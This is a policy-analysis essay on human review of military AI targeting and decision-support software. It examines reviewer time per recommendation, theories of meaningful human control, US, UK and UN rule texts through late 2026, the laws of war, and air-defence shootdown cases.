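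It is also doubtful that a reviewer could catch 60% of such errors. Subtle mistakes are hard to see, and officers who often produce unworkable plans themselves may not recognise one from someone else. But spotting a flaw in another person's plan can be easier than avoiding it in your own. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes human-only teams competing against teams with machines in DASH 2, so the Air Force may have the data to find out. The published results don't include how many flawed plans and how many good ones the officers rejected.

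The number of plans creates another problem. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Reviewing 6,000 solutions at ten minutes each would take 1,000 hours, and a commander wants only one good plan for each problem. So the software has to choose which few solutions an officer sees, and the officer can't reject a bad ranking without knowing what it left out.

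If a machine produces ten plans in eight seconds and the commander keeps the old 16-minute deadline, officers have about a minute and a half to examine each plan, or about five minutes each if they look at only three. If the commander wants an answer in one minute, the officers have about five seconds per plan.

A follow-up trial in May 2026 suggests that officers may use much of the saved time to do more work. One battle manager said that a task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the new tool they finished five or six tasks, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*. If they did so in an hour, each took roughly ten minutes, which is enough for a real check if the officers spend most of it looking for mistakes.

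## What do military rules require of the human, and do they reach decision support?

Governments wrote most of their rules on human judgement to cover autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Software that only recommends a target usually falls outside those rules, because a person still decides whether to attack. The laws of war bind that person, but none of the main texts on military AI sets a minimum time for checking a recommendation.

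Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that attention to autonomous weapons has overshadowed other military uses of AI, some of which may have more influence on the use of force. Campaigners coined the debate's main slogan, "meaningful human control", for autonomous weapons, though some of their demands fit decision support quite well.

### What makes control meaningful?

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, trace the slogan "meaningful human control" to a 2013 paper on British policy by Article 36, a British campaign group. The group takes its name from the treaty article that requires states to review new weapons. Later that year, it said such control would require the people responsible for an attack to have adequate information, including why a particular object was suggested as a target. A person would also have to take a positive action to start the attack, and somebody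 would have to be accountable for it.

An officer who approved one of Lavender's names in 20 seconds, after checking only that the target was male, would have taken the required positive action without having the required information.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned the slogan into a theory with two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

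Tracking means that the whole system, people and machines together, responds to the relevant moral reasons of its designers and users and to the relevant facts around it. For example, the system should hold fire if the aircraft on the screen is an airliner instead of a fighter. Tracing means that at least one designer or user understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

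On this account, having a person press a button is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. A speed limit that stops a battery from firing at airliners helps with tracking even if the crew isn't paying attention. An officer who approves right and wrong recommendations at the same rate adds nothing to tracking. The theory therefore allows more automation than the slogan suggests. But it doesn't specify how reliably a system must respond to the facts, so two people could accept both conditions and still disagree about whether Patriot met them in 2003.

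Bode and Watts, who study international relations, focus on the person at the console. They propose three conditions for meaningful control over a particular targeting decision:

1. The operator understands how the system makes targeting decisions, including known weaknesses such as trouble classifying tracks.
2. The operator understands the situation well enough.
3. The operator is able to scrutinise the machine's decisions instead of trusting them too much.

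They add that operators should be able to abort an attack. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did not meet the first two conditions and had almost no way to meet the third. Unlike Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, Bode and Watts consider control at the moment of use more important than anything people do while developing the weapon.

### What governments have promised

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon chose that phrase in 2012, avoiding the word "control", and kept it in the 2023 version. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government explained that "appropriate" is flexible because no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. It added that people can exercise judgement over force without manually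 controlling the weapon.

Other parts of the directive are more concrete, requiring realistic testing of weapons and controls that trained operators can easily understand. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them. However, the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this review, along with supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot and Aegis would presumably be exempt, even in their automatic modes.

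Britain's 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting its limits in advance. "Involvement" sounds weaker than "control", since an officer who only draws a search area on a map is involved. But the British wording at least makes clear that people may do their part hours before the weapon fires.

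The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy fits decision support much better. It covers military AI in general, including systems that draw conclusions or make predictions. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. These governments have agreed to train the people who use military AI so that they can make "appropriate context-informed judgments" and "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

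That clause addresses the right problem, but the declaration isn't legally binding and a government could meet it with little effort. An afternoon course about AI would probably count as training, even though practice at identifying targets without the software looks more promising.

American policy in 2026 has emphasised speed. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy for an "AI-first" force, which also required the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Under such contracts, a supplier's terms would no longer limit how the military uses its software; only the law and Pentagon policy would. The July bill would go further than any of these policies by requiring a particular check, the verification of AI-generated targets with a non-AI source.

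### Promises about nuclear weapons

Nuclear pledges seem to differ in whether they cover the computers that warn of an attack. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed only that humans should keep control over the decision itself.

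The word "informing" extends the rule to decision support. A warning display informs a decision about nuclear use, and so would a language model that drafted options for a president. The agreement between Biden and Xi would allow software to inform such a decision in these ways, as long as a person gave the order.

Even under the broader pledge, a government could keep someone involved in "informing" a president without giving that person the direct sensor data that officers used to expose the false alarm of June 1980. The pledges are also political statements that outsiders can't easily verify. The first version of the Political Declaration, from February 2023, contained the broader nuclear pledge, but the final version that November left it out.

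### How the UN text lost its detail

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so any state can block a text. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted elements for a possible agreement.

Their December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American, British and campaigners' vocabularies. It also listed what this would involve:

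- a human assessment of legal obligations
- limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements
- no significant change to the mission by the machine without human intervention
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time

Other clauses covered training, understandable displays, and measures to prevent automation bias "as much as possible". Most used "should" instead of "must", and none set a minimum time for an operator to decide.

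In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to keep this level of detail. It also wanted states to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because other targets can change status. If soldiers borrow a civilian bus for a day, a weapon may strike it after they have given it back. Target lists have the same problem, as the school in Minab showed, so the argument applies just as well to decision support.

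States did not keep the detail of the June draft. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of their chair's remarks to a later meeting. The fullest comparison of the two texts is in the South Korean news magazine 한겨레21. Its article *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) found that the final report dropped the limit on the number of engagements, the rule against machines changing their own missions, and the requirement that a weapon be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The final report also dropped a ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit.

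Israel objected to that ban, arguing that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available and that battlefields often produce surprises. The United States called the ban redundant. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the text without complaint and fully reflected existing law. If the ban only restated the law, as both the United States and Austria suggested, deleting it should have changed no state's obligations, though it may have removed a useful reminder.

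Losing traceability could do more practical harm. A delegate from the University of Nottingham defined it as recording and preserving a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that people can reconstruct them. Russia, India and Israel found terms such as "traceable" and "explainable" unclear. But without these records, an army can't measure how often its officers catch bad recommendations, and the Pentagon may already have this problem.

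The delegates also disagreed over word order. Some states preferred "control and human judgement", but Portugal and Pakistan objected that this could allow control without any human involvement. Pakistan had explained "human judgement" as answering questions such as whether a target is lawful, and "human control" as the ability to act on the answer, for example by stopping an attack.

They seem to have lost. In a closing statement on the final report, recorded in a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said that the words "control and human judgment" set no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control. That is one state's interpretation, but the text does not rule it out.

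Campaigners still thought the report was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty, although it did not fully reflect the progress made in the talks, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

### November 2026: "elaborate" instead of "negotiate"

A five-day review conference in Geneva had to decide whether to start those negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the conference in detail, though it plainly favours a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, other states had proposed the wording "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate".

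At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still included the phrase "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both the word "negotiate" and the prohibitions. An hour and a half later, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone. States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but its content and legal status remain open.

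Løvold and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) both blame the United States as well as Russia, and the CNA article attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers. But in Løvold's account of the last few hours of the talks, the objections came from Russia.

The outcome probably matters less for decision support than the headlines suggest. A director of the campaign Stop Killer Robots complained afterwards that armies were already using "AI in the targeting cycle". That is true, but the treaty campaigners wanted was about weapons and might not have covered software such as Lavender or Maven.

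### Would a system that only recommends be covered?

The September report defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" lethally, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Each part of the definition affects decision support differently.

The word "capable" extends the definition to weapons that have an automatic mode. Patriot can fire without approval, so on a literal reading the definition would cover it even while its crew approved every shot. Lavender can't fire at anything. Its output goes to an officer, and a decision to strike goes to a pilot, so people intervene after Lavender names someone and before a bomb is dropped.

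The definition doesn't depend on how well that person checks. Suppose an army connects target-selection software to a fleet of armed drones. If the drones attack whatever the software selects, the combination is an autonomous weapon. If the drones can't attack until an officer presses "approve", it probably falls outside the definition, even if the officer presses the button every three seconds all night. Both arrangements may kill the same people. Rules that apply only when no human intervenes can therefore give an army an incentive to add a nominal check.

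A broader reading is possible. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari points out that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", whereas the final report only requires them to be "operating together". Under the old wording, a military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery would not have been part of the weapon if the battery could fire without it. Sari argues that the new wording might cover parts of a network simply because they can help identify or select a target.

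This matters in practice because modern targeting networks combine systems in ways that change from hour to hour. One sensor may find the target, an analytical program may confirm it, and any of several weapons may attack it. If one of those weapons is autonomous, software like Maven could arguably become part of an autonomous weapon for the length of a mission. The chair of the expert group said the new wording meant much the same as the old, and Sari finds it unclear whether states intended anything broader. An army that wants to keep its planning software out of the rules will presumably take the chair's view.

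UN diplomats may find it easier to discuss decision support in a new UN forum on military uses of AI generally, which Vestner and Cleobury (2026) describe in *AI in the Military Domain*.

### What the laws of war ask of the reviewer

The laws of war apply regardless of the software used. The main treaty text is the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. Under its Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol. Many of its rules still bind them as customary law, though states disagree about the exact content of those rules.

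What counts as "feasible" depends largely on how much time there is. For a crew with a missile a minute away, it may mean a glance at the height and speed. For planners who chose a building weeks before, it could easily include looking at a recent photograph. If senior commanders did bypass warnings about old intelligence before the strike on Minab, as CNN's sources said, a lawyer would have good reason to ask whether they did everything feasible. The rule is much harder to apply to a junior officer who passes hundreds of names up the chain, because that officer may not be the one who decides on the attack.

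Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to determine whether a new weapon, "means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Whether that includes decision support is disputed. A program that sorts supply requests surely isn't a means of warfare, but one that produces most of an air force's targets affects who dies much more than a new rifle would. Sari notes that under the September definition, states might have to review components that aren't weapons at all. Such reviews would at least let lawyers ask how long the people checking a system's output will have and what they will see.

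The table compares what the texts offer a person who has to approve a recommendation.

| Text | Covers software that only recommends? | Minimum time | Information | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Additional Protocol | Yes, through the person who decides | None | Whatever it is feasible to check | Duty to cancel if the target proves not to be military |
| Directive 3000.09 | Only as part of a weapon | None | Controls that trained operators can understand | Clear procedures to deactivate functions |
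| British clause on human involvement | No | None | Not specified | Not specified |
| Political Declaration | Yes | None | Training in the system's limits | Ability to deactivate a misbehaving system |
| UN draft of December 2025 | Probably not | None | Training and understandable displays | Timely deactivation |
| Proposal by Bode and Watts | Written for weapons, but would fit | None | Understanding of the system and the situation | Ability to abort |

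None of these rules gives the reviewer a right to more time. An officer who has 20 seconds per name and wants ten minutes could argue that the law requires every feasible check, but a commander who is in a hurry also helps decide what is feasible.

### Has air defence already lowered the standard?

Bode and Watts think states have been setting a standard for human control for decades without announcing it. At least 89 armed forces use air-defence systems, and most discussions of autonomous weapons treat these systems as harmless because people supervise them. Bode and Watts catalogued the automated features of 28 such systems. They also studied failures involving four of these systems: the Vincennes incident, the Patriot shootdowns, Flight 752, and Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a missile destroyed over Ukraine in 2014.

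Bode and Watts call human control over air-defence systems "meaningless" in two senses. First, operators can't deliberate, because the systems are too fast and complex. Second, control has come to mean less as designers have handed over one task after another. People who once operated the weapon now monitor it, in roles that are "minimal but impossibly complex". Armed forces then come to regard this as the normal way to involve a human. If so, a treaty that required "appropriate" control could end up approving what air-defence crews already do, because everybody would judge what is appropriate by that practice.

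Their cases support this unevenly. Patriot fits very well, but the Vincennes does not, because its crew would have done better to rely more on Aegis. Flight 752 may not fit either, because there is no sign that software recommended the shot. The claim that control has declined also needs an earlier period to compare against, and gunners before computers hardly deliberated carefully. The US military did not simply accept what happened in 2003, since the Army later added oversight.

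The argument is stronger as a description of how people write rules. Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised base and ship defences from senior review. The December 2025 UN draft left open the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems". Americans for Responsible Innovation would exempt time-critical defence from its proposed five-second minimum. There are good reasons for such exceptions, but the exceptions remove safeguards from the kind of weapon with the best-documented record of killing the wrong people.

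### Certify the system or check each decision?

In a 2019 article, M. L. Cummings, who ran some of the experiments on missile supervision, proposed replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification." People are often bad at last-second decisions under stress, so she would have them test a weapon rigorously beforehand and allow its use only if it performs better than people would.

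The arithmetic often supports her argument. If a system is wrong 10% of the time, testing that led engineers to cut its error rate to 2% would do more good than a fairly careful reviewer who cut it to 4.5%, and the improvement would not depend on how alert the reviewer was at night.

But it takes a lot of testing to show that a rare error has become rarer. In 2003, Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. To be 95% confident that a new version did better, testers would need to see about 60,000 friendly flights without a mistaken shot. They could simulate that many, but a simulation includes only the faults somebody thought of. Probably nobody would have included a radar vehicle 107 degrees out of line.

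Testing also helps only if somebody fixes the problems it finds, and the US Army had not fully fixed Patriot's mislabelling by 2003. A system can also pass a test because the pass mark is too low. In Gaza, something like certification may even have weakened officers' later checks, because the Israeli army reportedly told them to defer to Lavender after a sample of names put its accuracy at 90%.

Certification is weakest for advice that nobody can grade, such as a language model's plan to deter an invasion. The person reading such advice may be the only safeguard, so it is more important that they have time and independent information.

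### The case for vague words

Military lawyers can reasonably defend the word "appropriate" against complaints that it is vague, because a ship with ten seconds to stop a missile and a staff planning tomorrow's strikes need different rules. If human review had to last at least five minutes, the ship could not defend itself. A minimum short enough for the ship, such as five seconds, would not protect a school that planners had weeks to examine. Officers might also treat a fixed minimum as all that is required, waiting until the time has passed and then approving everything. Flexible wording can cover weapons not yet invented, and more states will sign it.

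A rule that requires "appropriate" human judgment is almost impossible to break. If an officer approved 500 targets in a shift and a critic called that inappropriate, a commander could reply that it was appropriate in the context, and nothing in the directive would show who was right.

An army could keep the flexible principle and still set specific requirements for each task in its own orders. None of the texts prevents or requires this. For a building chosen in advance, for example, the army might require ten minutes of review and an image from the past month. For an incoming missile, it might set no minimum time but forbid automatic fire near airline routes. An officer who wanted more time could then point to a written order instead of arguing with a commander about what "appropriate" means.
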